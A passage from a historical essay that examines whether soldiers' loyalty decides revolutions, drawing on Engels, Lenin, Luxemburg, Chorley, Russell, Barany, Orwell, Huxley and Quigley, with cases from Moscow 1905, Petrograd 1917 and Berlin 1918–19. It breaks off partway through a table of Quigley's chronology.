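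Bushnell's evidence gives Plekhanov some support, because taking up arms did turn the garrison against the workers. But waiting was also risky. The government had already arrested the executive of the St Petersburg Soviet on 3 December, and Piatigorsk suggests that mutinous soldiers would have drifted back to obedience anyway once the government looked strong. Most of the Moscow leaders wanted to delay but felt they could not. If they missed a real chance, it was probably on 27 November, when soldiers offered to begin the rising themselves. Engels had written in 1884 that a German revolution was bound to begin in the army, but the Moscow socialists assumed that the workers would lead and the soldiers would follow.

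Lenin was right that soldiers waver and that speed and nerve can decide which side they take. It is less clear that more violence would have helped the uprising. He wanted to kill commanders, but in December 1905 the rebels mostly threatened ordinary soldiers with their bombs and revolvers, and the soldiers responded by obeying their officers.

A defeat could in principle support a revision of Engels if it showed that a new method had made modern troops much less effective. Kautsky's evidence for this was how long the Moscow rising lasted. He overstated its length, but the street fighting still took about nine days, more than twice as long as the June Days. However, Dubasov spent much of that time short of soldiers he dared to use, so the rising's length owed a great deal to the government holding back, and not only to the rebels' tactics. The casualties also count against Kautsky, since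 the new tactics inflicted 64 on the government's side, compared with at least 1,500 from the old barricades of June 1848. Moscow supports only the modest revision that small mobile groups could survive against artillery for longer than people who stayed behind a barricade.

Kautsky was also revising a cruder version of Engels's opinion, since Kautsky's journal had printed Engels's introduction without its paragraph on future street fighting.

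Connolly went further than Kautsky. He concluded from Moscow that regular soldiers in a city were "badly handicapped" against determined civilians, even under modern conditions. He thought the army would have lost the guns it brought into narrow streets if the insurgents had been decently armed. He chose Moscow because he believed the soldiers had stayed loyal, which would have made it a clear test of an army against a revolutionary force. He attributed the army's slowness to street fighting, but much of it came from the state of the garrison, so the test was less clear than he believed. The following Easter, Connolly helped lead a rising in Dublin, and British troops with artillery defeated it in less than a week.

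### Petrograd, February 1917

By early 1917 Russia had been at war with Germany and Austria-Hungary for two and a half years. The police had predicted riots over inflation and food shortages in Petrograd, as the capital was now called. The garrison had 180,000 men, many of them recent recruits or soldiers recovering from wounds.

On 23 February women textile workers went on strike and marched for bread, and other workers joined them. The protests grew on the 24th and became a general strike on the 25th. Nicholas heard the news that evening at army headquarters in Mogilev, hundreds of miles away, and demanded that the garrison restore complete order the next day. The authorities had largely avoided shooting until then. In response to the demand, the garrison's commander, General Sergei Khabalov, ordered his troops to fire on crowds that refused to disperse.

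The troops obeyed orders on Sunday 26 February. Taylor, in *The Army and the Revolution, 1917*, puts the dead at around 100 and judges that the government prevailed that day. Early on the 27th, a training detachment of the Volynsky Regiment, which had fired on a crowd the day before, refused to go out again. The men killed their commander and went to the neighbouring barracks to bring out other units. They had good reason to hurry, because the government could not execute a whole garrison as it would a few hundred mutineers. More than 65,000 soldiers had mutinied by the end of the day, and over 170,000, nearly the whole garrison, by 1 March.

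The garrison had machine guns, which could do far more damage to a crowd than the rifles of 1895. They made no difference to the result because the soldiers who operated them changed sides with the rest of the garrison. A machine-gun regiment stationed at Oranienbaum, on the coast west of the city, marched in to join the revolution.

The government still had millions of men at the front. On the 27th Nicholas ordered General Nikolai Ivanov to retake the capital with troops from there, and General Mikhail Alekseev, the chief of staff, began assembling what he called the "most solid and reliable" units. Nicholas left for the royal residence outside Petrograd the next morning. His train turned away after reports that revolutionaries had seized stations along the line, and he ended up at Pskov, the headquarters of the Northern Front.

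Meanwhile Alekseev changed his mind. He heard that a committee of the Duma, the parliament, was restoring order, and a Duma member who had taken over the transport ministry telegraphed railwaymen at every station to keep the trains running. Alekseev needed those trains to supply the front. At about 1 a.m. on 1 March he sent Ivanov a telegram recommending negotiation. Ivanov only reached his destination at nine that night, without his reinforcements, and around midnight Nicholas told him to halt. On the 2nd Alekseev asked the front commanders for their opinion, and they all accepted that the tsar had to abdicate. Nicholas did so that day, and his brother refused the throne on the next.

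Some historians think that Alekseev came close to insubordination. Taylor disagrees, since Alekseev never refused an order and had good reason to doubt that the operation would work. Taylor also rejects the idea that the generals conspired to remove the tsar. They wanted above all to keep fighting the war, and feared that a battle for the capital would spread the revolution to their own men. So nobody found out whether front-line soldiers would have fired on Petrograd.

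A railway helps a government only if the people who run it cooperate. Engels had not allowed for this when he counted railways among the things that favoured governments. In 1905 a strike held up a regiment on its way from Poland to Moscow, and the government had to send the Semyonovsky Guards instead. In February 1917 the revolution's supporters controlled enough of the railway to divert the tsar's train and make his generals cautious.

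February also complicates Bushnell's finding that violence hardens soldiers. Troops who fired in 1905 became angrier, but the Volynsky men mutinied the morning after they fired in 1917. One likely reason is that most of the crowds in 1917 were not shooting at the soldiers, and killing an unarmed striker affects a soldier differently from seeing a comrade killed. The men of 1917 also faced the prospect of being sent to the front, and a long war had weakened discipline everywhere.

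### Germany in November 1918 and January 1919

Germany had been Engels's main concern, and by 1918 its army had machine guns, flamethrowers, poison gas and aircraft. In late October, with defeat certain, the naval command planned a last attack on the British fleet. Crews at Wilhelmshaven refused to sail. Arrests there led to a full mutiny at Kiel in early November, and many of the soldiers sent to suppress it joined in or gave up their weapons. Councils of workers and soldiers took over one city after another.

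On 9 November 1918, workers in Berlin left their factories and marched to the barracks. Most of the garrison would not fight them, nor would a rifle battalion that the command had brought in because it seemed especially dependable, and there was very little shooting. At army headquarters in Belgium, General Wilhelm Groener told Kaiser Wilhelm II that the army would march home in good order under its generals, but not under him. The chancellor announced the Kaiser's abdication that day and handed his office to Friedrich Ebert, the leader of the Social Democrats.

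Ebert soon had trouble finding soldiers of his own. On 24 December the army shelled the royal palace in Berlin, which mutinous sailors were occupying in a dispute over pay. A crowd pushed in among the attacking troops and argued with them, and the attack collapsed. Ebert's government then relied increasingly on the Freikorps, volunteer units that officers recruited from former soldiers and students. Many of these volunteers hated the revolution.

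Between the failed attack and the arrival of the volunteers, on 31 December 1918, Rosa Luxemburg presented the programme of the new Communist Party of Germany to its founding congress. Her speech, *Our Program and the Political Situation* (Luxemburg, 1918), called Engels's 1895 introduction a classic statement of the opinions that had ruined German socialism. She said its argument against street fighting had led the Social Democrats to treat parliament as the only means of struggle, and so to vote for war credits on 4 August 1914. It had also led them to regard the army, despite all the workers in its ranks, as completely closed to socialist influence. In her view, when Engels called it mad to fight soldiers armed with the latest weapons, he was assuming that anyone in uniform would always support the ruling class. After November 1918, this seemed to her an almost incomprehensible mistake.

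This is wrong as a criticism of Engels, because he had put his hopes in socialist conscripts. Luxemburg could not have known most of his letters or the passages the party had cut from his introduction, but even in the printed version he made the outcome of a rising depend on how the troops behaved. She defended Engels's character by saying that the party's parliamentary leaders had pressed him to write the introduction for use against its left wing, but the correspondence shows that they asked him to soften it.

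Luxemburg was more accurate about the party. People who remember the rifles but forget that their effect depended on the soldiers' loyalty will conclude that soldiers are a fixed obstacle, and will see no reason to try to win them over. They turn a tactical claim into an absolute one. Luxemburg had watched a whole movement make this mistake, but she was wrong to attribute it to Engels.

The rising that tested Luxemburg's view began five days later, on 5 January 1919. The government had dismissed Berlin's police chief, who belonged to the radical left, and a huge protest that day ended with armed groups occupying the newspaper district, including the offices of *Vorwärts*. A revolutionary committee declared Ebert's government deposed. It had counted on the garrison's support, but the main units, including the sailors from the palace, stayed neutral. The crowds waited in the cold for instructions,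 then went home. On 11 January volunteer troops shelled the *Vorwärts* building and took it, and within two days they had retaken the other occupied buildings. Soldiers murdered Luxemburg on 15 January.

A few thousand men were willing to shoot for Ebert in January 1919, or at least against the Communists, whereas hardly anyone had been willing to shoot for the Kaiser in November 1918, although the weapons were the same. The January insurgents also had much less support. Most workers' organisations wanted the national election due on 19 January, in which Ebert's party came first, so the insurgents were rising against a government with a better claim to speak for the public than the Kaiser's. There was the same contrast in Paris between February and June 1848.

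### What is left of the claims

The absolute claim does not survive 1917. Two governments with magazine rifles, machine guns and modern artillery fell to mass revolts within two years.

The period did not refute the tactical claim, but it added little support for it. Wherever troops went on fighting, in Moscow after 10 December and in Berlin in January, they beat the insurgents. Yet the Moscow squads had 80 rifles, so their defeat is weak evidence of how a well-armed rising would have done. Berlin is better evidence against Connolly's view, because the insurgents had plenty of the rifles and machine guns that the army's collapse had left all over the city, and they still lost quickly. But they mostly waited in buildings to be attacked, which Engels had criticised in 1895 and Lenin in 1906.

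The revolutions of February 1917 and November 1918 both fit the conditional rule that no revolution succeeds against an intact army. Germany fits it easily, since sailors, garrisons and generals all refused to fight for the Kaiser, and contemporaries could see this before he fell. Russia fits less well. The garrison had plainly broken, but the front-line army was much larger and still under orders. It fails the definition of an intact army only because the tsar was not *able* to use all of it, with the Germans opposite and the railways in doubt. In February 1848 the rule depended on the word "willing" in the same way. Each reading is fair, but the rule is weaker than it looks because it needs a different part of its definition for each case.

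An observer in Moscow on 2 December 1905 would have concluded from the army's mutinies that it was not intact, but ten days later it was winning. Counting disaffected soldiers therefore cannot establish in advance whether an army will hold. That depends on whether enough of them refuse when the order comes, which can change within days.

A revolution could fail even when the army was broken. Dubasov won with a garrison he mostly distrusted, and Ebert won after the old army had largely dissolved. In Nizhny Novgorod in December 1905, about 100 Cossacks put down a workers' rising once they had artillery. Governments still needed men who were willing to fire, but better weapons reduced the number they needed from most of an army to a few thousand in a large city, and sometimes to a hundred.

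## Chorley's rule about armies, 1943, and its tests

Lenin, Trotsky and Luxemburg wrote about soldiers' loyalty while they were trying to win it. In *Armies and the Art of Revolution*, Chorley (1943) studied the subject historically, asking what part armies had played in the success and failure of revolutions. Her cases included the American and French Revolutions, Garibaldi's campaigns in Italy and the Irish War of Independence. She relied on other historians' research and had few predecessors. Taylor, writing about the Russian army decades later, knew of no other book on civil–military relations and revolution.

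*Armies and Revolutions*, a review in The Spectator in February 1944, describes Chorley's conclusion as an attempt to work out what kind of armed forces would not "clash with the progressive drive of the community". So she was concerned about armies that obstruct elected governments as well as armies that abandon kings. She discussed the Curragh incident of 1914, when British cavalry officers in Ireland said they would accept dismissal rather than act against the opponents of Irish self-government. The reviewer complained that she called it a mutiny.

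Later writers mostly remember Chorley for the conditional rule, but they state it differently. Barany's *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions* (2013) attributes the strict version to her and to Diana Russell, a sociologist who studied the question in the 1970s: revolutions fail if the army stays intact and the government uses it effectively. Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) cites both women for the weaker claim that a transfer of power is unlikely while the government keeps complete control of the military. The Spectator's reviewer, reading the book when it was new, understood her main thesis to be that the army's political position and actions "generally" determine whether a revolution succeeds.

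A few revolutions that beat an intact army would refute the strict version, but not necessarily the other two. The reviewer's version also covers failed revolutions, so the insurgents' defeat in Berlin in January 1919, after the old army had largely dissolved, is weak evidence against it. The defeat is not evidence against the strict version, which covers only what a revolution needs to win.

### Similar rules, different demands

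Lenin, as quoted by Barany, held that no mass revolution can triumph without the *help* of part of the old regime's armed forces. On this view, it is not enough for soldiers to stand aside. The sociologist Stanislaw Andrzejewski wrote in 1954 that "no revolt can succeed" as long as the government keeps the army's loyalty. Under his rule, a revolt could succeed if the soldiers merely went home, since they would no longer be loyal. But the rule makes no exception for a loyal army that the government cannot use, so it is easier to refute than Chorley's.

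Trotsky wrote in his history of the Russian Revolution that the fate of every revolution is at a certain point "decided by a break in the disposition of the army" (quoted by Gallopin in *If a Dictator Rises, Protest, Even Armed Resistance, Won't Work*). By this account, the army may stay loyal at first, as it did in Petrograd until the fifth day.

The American historian Crane Brinton stated a similar rule five years before Chorley. In *The Anatomy of Revolution*, Brinton (1938) compared the English revolution of the 1640s with the American, French and Russian ones, and asked readers to extend his conclusions to other revolutions only with "caution and humility". All four revolutions succeeded, so the comparison cannot show whether armies were more loyal in revolutions that failed.

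The political scientist Ted Gurr treated the matter as one of degree. In Tilly's account, he argued that internal war becomes more likely as the dissidents' coercive strength approaches the government's. Suppose that 200 armed rebels face 1,000 soldiers, a ratio of 0.2. If 300 soldiers go home, the ratio rises to 0.29. If those 300 join the rebels, it rises to 0.71, because each one weakens the army and strengthens the rebels. This is a reason to take Lenin's demand for help seriously, even if standing aside is sometimes enough. But this calculation counts all soldiers equally, and better weapons make some matter more than others, so the rebels gain much more if the 300 are the gunners.

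### Why armies fail their governments

According to the contents list on AbeBooks, Chorley gave separate chapters to the effect of failure in war, discontent in the armed forces, fraternisation, and the political character of the armed forces.

Defeat discredits a government with its officers, who blame the politicians for starting the war or running it badly. By the end of a long losing campaign, the ranks may be falling apart too. Barany's examples are the Paris Commune and the revolutions of 1918 in Germany, Austria and Hungary. Tilly points out that war gives a government many more men and weapons than it has in peacetime, but no guarantee that it will keep control of them. Defeat and demobilisation are dangerous because the government loses that control while the weapons remain.

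Defeat in war does not by itself determine whether a revolution succeeds, however. Russia had just lost a war in 1905 and was losing another in February 1917, but only the 1917 revolution overthrew the tsar. Barany attributes the difference to clear direction from the government in 1905 and confused direction in 1917. This explanation fits Moscow and Petrograd badly, since Dubasov had to beg for troops in Moscow in 1905 and the tsar's order to Petrograd in 1917 was clear.

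Soldiers also have their own complaints about pay, food, promotion and when they can go home. A government can often settle these quickly. In Moscow, better rations and news of early discharge helped bring mutinous units back. An army worried about its standing is harder to buy off. The Egyptian army in 2011 was well paid and ran a substantial part of the economy, but by Barany's account it resented losing influence to the internal security services and despised the president's son, the intended successor.

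Fraternisation works best on ordinary soldiers, sergeants and junior officers. They are often badly paid and treated, and have less to gain than their generals if the regime survives. Barany lists revolutions in which insurgents used it widely, from France in 1789 to most of the Arab revolts of 2011. But other troops later crushed two of the revolts on the list, the Paris Commune and Hungary in 1956. The Hungarians had won over much of their own army, but the Soviet army defeated them.

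The social make-up of the army affects who is likely to listen. Officers from old military families will probably like a revolution less than officers who joined to improve their social position. Volunteers have chosen military discipline and are more likely to follow their commanders than conscripts, who, if the draft is fair, resemble the population they may have to shoot at. Governments are therefore careful about whom they arm. The Soviet Union generally sent conscripts to distant republics in mixed units, and put men from some Muslim nationalities in unarmed construction battalions. Bahrain's Sunni rulers have made it difficult for the Shia majority to join the army.

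Barany thinks that nearly all major revolts of this century bear out the difference between conscripts and volunteers. He lists seven that succeeded in countries with conscript armies, including Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Tunisia in 2011, and four that failed against professional ones: Burma in 2007, Zimbabwe in 2008, Iran in 2009 and Bahrain in 2011. The pattern is probably real, but the list makes it look neater than it is. Iran conscripts its young men, so it belongs in the second group only if we judge it by the volunteer militia that did much of the repression. The list also omits Syria, whose conscript army had been fighting an uprising for two years when Barany wrote.

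### Armies that obeyed and still lost

The American War of Independence looks like a counterexample to the rule. British soldiers obeyed orders and, according to *Armies in Revolution*, won most of the open battles. But the Americans could retreat beyond the reach of the slow British columns and regroup, while the British had to scatter their forces to guard against attack from many directions. At Trenton and Princeton, the Americans concentrated their forces and struck quickly. In the south, Nathanael Greene preserved his army by retreating through the Carolinas and Virginia instead of risking it in one battle.

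The British also faced a rival government. By the mid-1770s, as Tilly describes, the colonists had built committees, assemblies and courts parallel to the British ones, and many people took directions from them. An army that wins a battle and moves on leaves such a government in place. From 1778 Britain was also at war with France.

The Spectator's reviewer found Chorley's handling of the American War of Independence particularly impressive. The strict rule can accommodate the war because it requires a government to have a loyal army and to be able to use it effectively. Britain's army was loyal, but the government could not use it well across an ocean and over so large a territory. Andrzejewski's version lacks the second requirement, so the war refutes it unless he meant to exclude colonies.

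The exception is fair, since anyone could have measured the distance in 1775, but it narrows the rule a good deal. The rule now covers governments that can reach the rebels with most of their troops, which usually means risings in a country's own cities. It applies much less to rebels in remote or rough country, where, as Tilly notes, suppression costs more.

Governments that have enough troops and lose anyway cause more trouble for the rule. Tilly distinguishes between a government that lacks the means to suppress a revolt, one that uses its means badly and one that is inhibited from using them. He warns that inefficient governments almost always claim they lacked the means. The historian William Langer thought the revolutions of 1848 would never have occurred if the authorities had not bungled their repression. Tilly agrees that governments then had the advantage in men, weapons, supplies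 and technique, but he thinks popular movements and the middle classes' attachment to civil liberties restrained them from using it.

It matters for Chorley's rule which of these is right. A historian can count troops without knowing who won. But people tend to diagnose "bungling" after a government has lost, and a defender of the rule could find some in almost any defeat. Inhibition lies between the two. In Ireland, British troops obeyed orders until the truce of 1921, and the government then negotiated instead of sending many more. We can read its reasons in the record, but it is hard to say what "full use" of the army would have meant there.

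### Russell's fourteen rebellions

Russell, in *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* (1974), tried to measure disloyalty. Tilly sets out her cases and method. She compared fourteen mass rebellions of the twentieth century, half of them successful:

- successes: Albania 1924, Afghanistan 1929, Brazil 1930, Mexico 1911, China 1949, Bolivia 1952 and Cuba 1959;
- failures: Cuba 1912, Honduras 1933, Austria 1934, Spain 1934, Colombia 1948, Italy 1949 and Burma 1953.

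She defined a rebellion as a violent power struggle that threatens to overthrow the regime, and counted it as a success if the rebels or their chosen representatives took power. She improved on Brinton by including failures. But her definition excludes unarmed revolutions, and none of her fourteen cases was a war against a colonial power, so the study omits the hardest cases for the rule. At least one success, Brazil in 1930, was also close to a coup, because senior commanders removed the president before the rebels reached the capital.

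Russell scored each armed force on how disloyal it was, when it became disloyal and how much of it was involved.

| Score | Degree of disloyalty | When it began | Share of the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fought willingly | Never, or in the last 5% of the rebellion | 0–1% |
| 0.5 | (not used) | (not used) | 2–10% |
| 1 | Fought unwillingly, for example surrendered readily | Near the end, in the last 6–25% | 11–25% |
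| 2 | Stood by or ran away | In the middle, from 26% to 75% of the way through | 26–50% |
| 3 | Helped the rebels, for example with arms or battle plans | Near the beginning, in the first 6–25% | 51–95% |
| 4 | Fought for the rebels | From the start, in the first 5% | 96–100% |

She multiplied the three figures to get a basic score from 0 to 64, and made adjustments where a country had several forces or a rebellion had several phases. If a third of an army stands aside from the midpoint onwards, the score is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. If one soldier in twenty fights for the rebels from the first day, the score is 4 × 4 × 0.5, which is also 8, though the situation is very different. If the entire army changes sides in the final hours, the score is 4 × 0 × 4, or zero.

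On average the successful rebellions scored much higher, though there was some overlap. The Burmese rebellion failed although it had wide support in the armed forces, and the Cuban revolution succeeded although defections from the army of the dictator Fulgencio Batista were few and late. But no rebellion succeeded without some disloyalty well before the end.

Tilly calls this last finding her most controversial, since soldiers may simply see which side is winning and join it. He still thinks the results look solid, because the score takes account of timing. That answers only part of the objection, because soldiers can often guess the winner well before the end. The scale ignores soldiers who change sides in the last 5 per cent of a rebellion, which is about five weeks if the rebellion lasts two years. A soldier who deserts three months before the end may be following events as much as causing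 them, and this is a particular worry in a case like Cuba.

The sample is also small. If one successful rebellion in five defeated an army with no earlier disloyalty, a random sample of seven successes would still include no such case about a fifth of the time. The standard of "some disloyalty" is also easy to meet, because in a long war most armies have a few men who surrender readily. Russell's comparison of averages is better evidence than her finding of some disloyalty in all seven successes. The comparison supports the claim that disloyalty greatly improves the rebels' chances, but only modestly supports the claim that they can never win without it.

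### Cuba and South Africa

Russell argued that South Africa had not had a mass rebellion like Cuba's because its army was all white and willing to fight for apartheid, while the Cuban army was at best reluctant to fight for Batista. She rated South Africa as more repressive than Batista's Cuba, so it should have had a rebellion first if repression breeds revolution, as many people supposed.

Fitch, reviewing the book in *More on the Military in Politics*, found the question interesting but was unimpressed by the rest. Fitch called the evidence "rather slim" and said the book relied heavily on secondary sources and used complex formulae to reach a fairly simple hypothesis. Nearly half of the book was sketchy summaries of how Russell had coded each country, and Fitch thought it should probably have been an article. Aya (1979), in *Theories of Revolution Reconsidered*, was more appreciative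 and singled Russell out for stressing armed force when most theorists were writing about popular frustration.

Fitch's complaint about the evidence is fair, and the comparison has another weakness. The fourteen rebellions help explain why some rebellions win, but South Africa is supposed to show why one never started. An army's loyalty may well explain both, since a loyal army can make people think a rising is hopeless, but the fourteen rebellions are evidence only about why rebellions win. The comparison's great merit is that Russell judged the South African army by who served in it, before anybody knew how apartheid would end. Apartheid ended in 1994 through negotiation and an election while the army still obeyed the government, so an army can protect a government from overthrow without keeping it in power for ever.

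### Predicting what an army will do

Barany thinks an analyst who knows a country well can make a highly educated guess in advance about what its army will do in a revolution. He would look first at the army itself, then at how the state treats it, then at the protesters and the wider society, and last at other countries.

In his view, the army's internal cohesion matters most. An army may split between ethnic or religious groups, between the services, between generations of officers, or between the regular troops and a favoured guard. Rulers create guards because they distrust the regulars, but this can make the problem worse. In 1960 President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana set up a company-sized guard, which grew to 1,200 men in six years and deepened the regular officers' resentment. In Ethiopia, the Imperial Guard itself attempted a coup in December 1960.

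On the state's side, Barany asks whether the regime pays and equips its soldiers properly, what the generals think of it, and whether it gives them clear orders. Commanders who have never been allowed to make decisions may freeze in a crisis. The size of a crowd affects whether the army comes out onto the streets, but has no clear link to whether soldiers shoot. Soldiers are much less likely to fire on a crowd of men, women and children with varied politics than on radical young men. Soldiers also tend to answer violence with violence, as they did in Moscow in 1905. An army with a record of killing and torture has its own reasons to fear even a popular revolution. Foreign intervention or the recent fall of a ruler in a neighboring country can also change the generals' calculations.

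Barany's list is a sensible guide to what to examine, but it would be hard to prove wrong. He says that the weight of each factor depends on the country and that no model can do the analysis. He applies the list to Romania in 1989, Burma in 2007, and Tunisia and Bahrain in 2011, and acknowledges that he does so in hindsight. With about a dozen factors and no fixed weights, the list could explain the opposite outcomes nearly as well.

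A forecast is a better test, and Barany made one in passing. In June 2013 he expected Syria's commanders, most of whom belonged to the ruling family's Alawite minority, to fight to the end because the rebels would show them no mercy. The army fought for another eleven years before it collapsed in December 2024.

### Whether the rule is circular

The conditional rule becomes true by definition if a government's fall counts as proof that its army was not intact. Aya found that the conclusions of several well-known theories of revolution were trivially true in the same way. To avoid this, a historian has to classify the army using evidence from before the outcome and keep that classification afterwards.

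There is quite a lot of such evidence:

- **Obedience to orders.** Unit records and courts martial show whether soldiers advanced or fired when their officers told them to.
- **Desertion and mutiny.** Armies usually count their missing men, and the rate over the preceding months is a warning sign.
- **Commanders' private estimates.** Dubasov gave his low count of reliable men in Moscow before he had won.
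- **Recruitment.** It is usually public knowledge whether soldiers are conscripts, and which regions, classes and religions they come from.
- **Rewards and control.** Tófalvi (2012), in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change*, treats these as the two basic ways to create loyalty. Pay, arrears and promotions are all measurable.
- **Troops within reach.** This means the number of soldiers that the government could bring to the rising within days, given distance, transport and other wars.
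- **The ruler's instructions.** An order like Bugeaud's in February 1848, to negotiate before firing, shows that the government was holding back while it still had an army.

The earliest evidence is the least reliable. An army's recruitment and pay are known years ahead, but they only make its troops more or less likely to stay loyal. Mutinies are a stronger sign, but they were misleading in Russia in late 1905. The best measure is whether troops obey orders, but that evidence comes very late. The Petrograd garrison was intact by that measure on 26 February 1917 and broken by the following evening, three days before the tsar abdicated. That is early enough to keep the rule from being circular, but not much use for prediction.

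Even with good measurements, the rule could have cause and effect backwards, with armies breaking up because revolutions are already winning. Some soldiers do wait to see who will win, as one Moscow regiment did in 1905, but the men of the Volynsky Regiment mutinied when the government had just prevailed on the streets. Such mutinies are the best evidence that the army's choice can decide a revolution and doesn't just follow from its outcome.

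The strict rule would be false if a government had most of its army within reach, ordered it to use full force, was obeyed, and still fell to a mass revolt. Of Russell's seven successes, Cuba seems to come closest.

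## Orwell's argument that costly weapons favour tyranny, 1945

Two years after Chorley's study of the soldiers who carried a government's weapons, George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb* considered who could make the weapons. The left-wing weekly *Tribune* published the essay on 19 October 1945, about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Orwell complained that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had hardly discussed how difficult the bomb was to manufacture, which he considered the question of most urgent interest to everyone.

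When the atomic bomb was still a rumour, many people supposed that almost anybody could build one once physicists had split the atom. Orwell thought that a bomb so easy to build would have wiped out the distinction between great and small states and greatly weakened the state's power over the individual. But he gathered from President Truman's remarks that the bomb was fantastically expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to make it. In that case, he thought, it might simply intensify the trends of the previous dozen years.

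### The rule and the forecast

Orwell then proposed, as a general rule, that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend to be ages of despotism, but that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes inherently tyrannical, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nothing can counter it.

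Orwell began with the flintlock musket, which was fairly efficient and simple enough to make almost anywhere. He thought this combination had allowed the American and French revolutions to succeed. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still make it, and it was cheap, easy to smuggle and economical with ammunition. Boers, Bulgarians, Ethiopians, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After the rifle, in Orwell's view, every development had favoured the state against the individual and the industrial country against the backward one. He counted five states able to wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. He thought the trend might reverse if someone discovered a weapon, or a method of fighting, that did not depend on huge industrial plants.

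Orwell expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within a few years. He thought the surviving great powers would probably agree tacitly never to use it against one another, and would use it or threaten to use it only against people who could not retaliate. He adopted the prediction of James Burnham, an American political writer, that three super-states would divide the world. A self-elected oligarchy would rule each of them, and none could conquer the others. The result might be an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity", in which each state lived in a permanent "cold war" with its neighbours.

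Orwell's essay is more cautious than its reputation suggests. He presented his rule about cheap and costly weapons as generally true, and had no doubt that people could find exceptions. The rule also concerns whole ages, so a single successful revolution cannot refute it. He wrote that the bomb "may" finally leave exploited classes and peoples unable to revolt, but did not say that it would.

### What Orwell left out

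Engels and Chorley both thought that a revolt's outcome depended largely on what the soldiers did. Orwell did not mention soldiers' loyalty. In his account, a weapon strengthens whoever can make and own it, regardless of who fires it.

Engels had made a similar point in 1895 about factory-made cartridges. Yet he thought modern rifles had made an uprising harder, while Orwell called the rifle a democratic weapon. Both could be right, because a cheap weapon can still be out of reach for the people who want to rebel. Engels was thinking of workers in Berlin who would have to arm themselves from gun shops, and Orwell's main examples were whole peoples who could buy or smuggle rifles from abroad.

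The battleship fits Orwell's argument poorly. It was among the most expensive weapons of its day, but the German revolution of November 1918 grew out of a mutiny in the battle fleet. A battleship needed a crew of around a thousand, any of whom might refuse orders. Tanks and bombers have much smaller crews, but they also depend on mechanics and on the people who supply fuel and transport, so the government still has to keep many people on its side.

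Powerful weapons can also reduce the number of men a ruler has to trust, as the Cossacks' artillery did in Nizhny Novgorod in 1905. So a weapon's cost and complexity can strengthen or weaken obedience, and we cannot tell which from the price alone.

### Huxley's turn to non-violence

In *Science, Liberty and Peace*, first published in New York in 1946, the novelist Aldous Huxley (1947) took a similar view of modern weapons but reached a different conclusion about revolution. The essay opens with Tolstoy's warning that when a few people oppress the majority, every victory over nature increases the oppressors' power. Huxley thought that applied science was one of several causes of the decline of liberty. He wrote that the tank, the flame-thrower and the bomber had "made nonsense of the old techniques of popular revolt", and that better transport and communications had greatly strengthened the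 police. He argued that people in the past had owed much of their freedom to the inefficiency of their governments.

Huxley wrote that in 1848 the sporting gun was a match for the soldiers' muskets, and that a barricade gave enough protection against cavalry and muzzle-loading cannon. This overstates the protection a barricade gave, since Cavaignac's forces beat the Paris insurgents with such weapons that June. Huxley then claimed that the side with tanks, planes and flame-throwers "cannot fail to defeat" a side that has, at best, small arms and hand grenades. Orwell had listed the hand grenade among the democratic weapons a year earlier. But his rule applied only while there was no answer to the simple weapon, and Huxley evidently thought the tank was an answer.

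Huxley concluded that the many had to resist the few in a field where technological superiority did not count. Where a government kept to democratic rules, people could vote, strike, petition and campaign. Under other governments, he recommended satyagraha, Gandhi's method of non-violent direct action, in which people refuse to co-operate, break the law openly and accept the suffering that follows. It had achieved notable successes in South Africa and India against what looked like overwhelming military odds.

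Some people doubted that the method would suit the West. Huxley quoted the Indian writer Krishnalal Shridharani, who thought Western countries had more of the discipline and public spirit it required. Huxley also pointed to the Germans of the Ruhr, who resisted French occupation this way in 1923. Their movement eventually broke down, which he attributed to a lack of preparation.

Huxley admitted that satyagraha might fail against a completely ruthless opponent. He argued that even then people would be no worse off materially than if they had submitted or had fought and lost. The comparison with submission is doubtful, because disobedience may lead a government to kill or imprison people it would otherwise have left alone.

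Huxley later called satyagraha "the only hope of future revolutions", since he thought it highly unlikely that the masses could force concessions from rulers with atomic missiles. He ruled out armed revolution but recommended nonviolent resistance, so he did not claim that new weapons had made every popular revolution impossible.

He referred readers to Shridharani's book for a full account of how the method worked. It may have worked partly through what Engels called moral effect. Some support for this comes from Russia, where soldiers hardened against armed insurgents in Moscow in 1905 but not against mostly unarmed crowds in Petrograd in 1917.

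The essay had little influence. Martin (2001), *The vision of Aldous Huxley*, reports that reviewers' reactions ranged from mild criticism to open hostility and that later peace researchers hardly mentioned it. Martin also thinks Huxley did not foresee that sophisticated weapons would let a fairly small professional force wage war without mobilising the whole population. If so, a government may have fewer soldiers whom protesters could win over.

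Writing about Gandhi in January 1949, Orwell doubted that Gandhi's non-violent methods could work in a country where opponents of the regime disappeared in the middle of the night. He observed that Gandhi had always been able to command publicity, and argued that nobody could start a mass movement without a free press and the right of assembly. He thought the Russian masses could practise civil disobedience only if the same idea occurred to all of them at once, and he doubted that even this would make a difference. The obstacles he described were secret police and censorship, which do not require tanks or atomic bombs.

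### Quigley's amateur and specialist weapons

The American historian Carroll Quigley developed a theory much like Orwell's in more detail. In *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (Quigley 1983), published after his death, he called a weapon "amateur" if an ordinary man could buy it with no more than a year's savings and master it in weeks or months. He called weapons that are expensive and difficult to use "specialist". He argued that a minority cannot easily force the majority to obey when most men can get the best weapons, but that if only a minority can get them, the government that commands that minority tends to become more authoritarian.

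Orwell placed the golden age of amateur weapons around 1880, when an American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than a hundred dollars. He put the knight and the castle of about 1100 at the other extreme, since not one man in a hundred could afford them. He claimed that in 1880 no government could obtain better weapons than the ordinary citizen, but he left out artillery, which governments had by then been using against their own cities for fifty years.

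Quigley set out the whole pattern in a chronology of the West. These are the changes in weapons and the matching changes in politics, with the delay between them.

| Change in weapons | Change in politics | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| To specialist, 3000 BC | To authoritarian, 2500 BC | 500 years |
| To amateur, 600 BC | To democratic, 500 BC | 100 years |
| To specialist, 400 BC | To authoritarian, 350 BC | 50 years |
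| To amateur, 1780 | To democratic, 1830 | 50 years |
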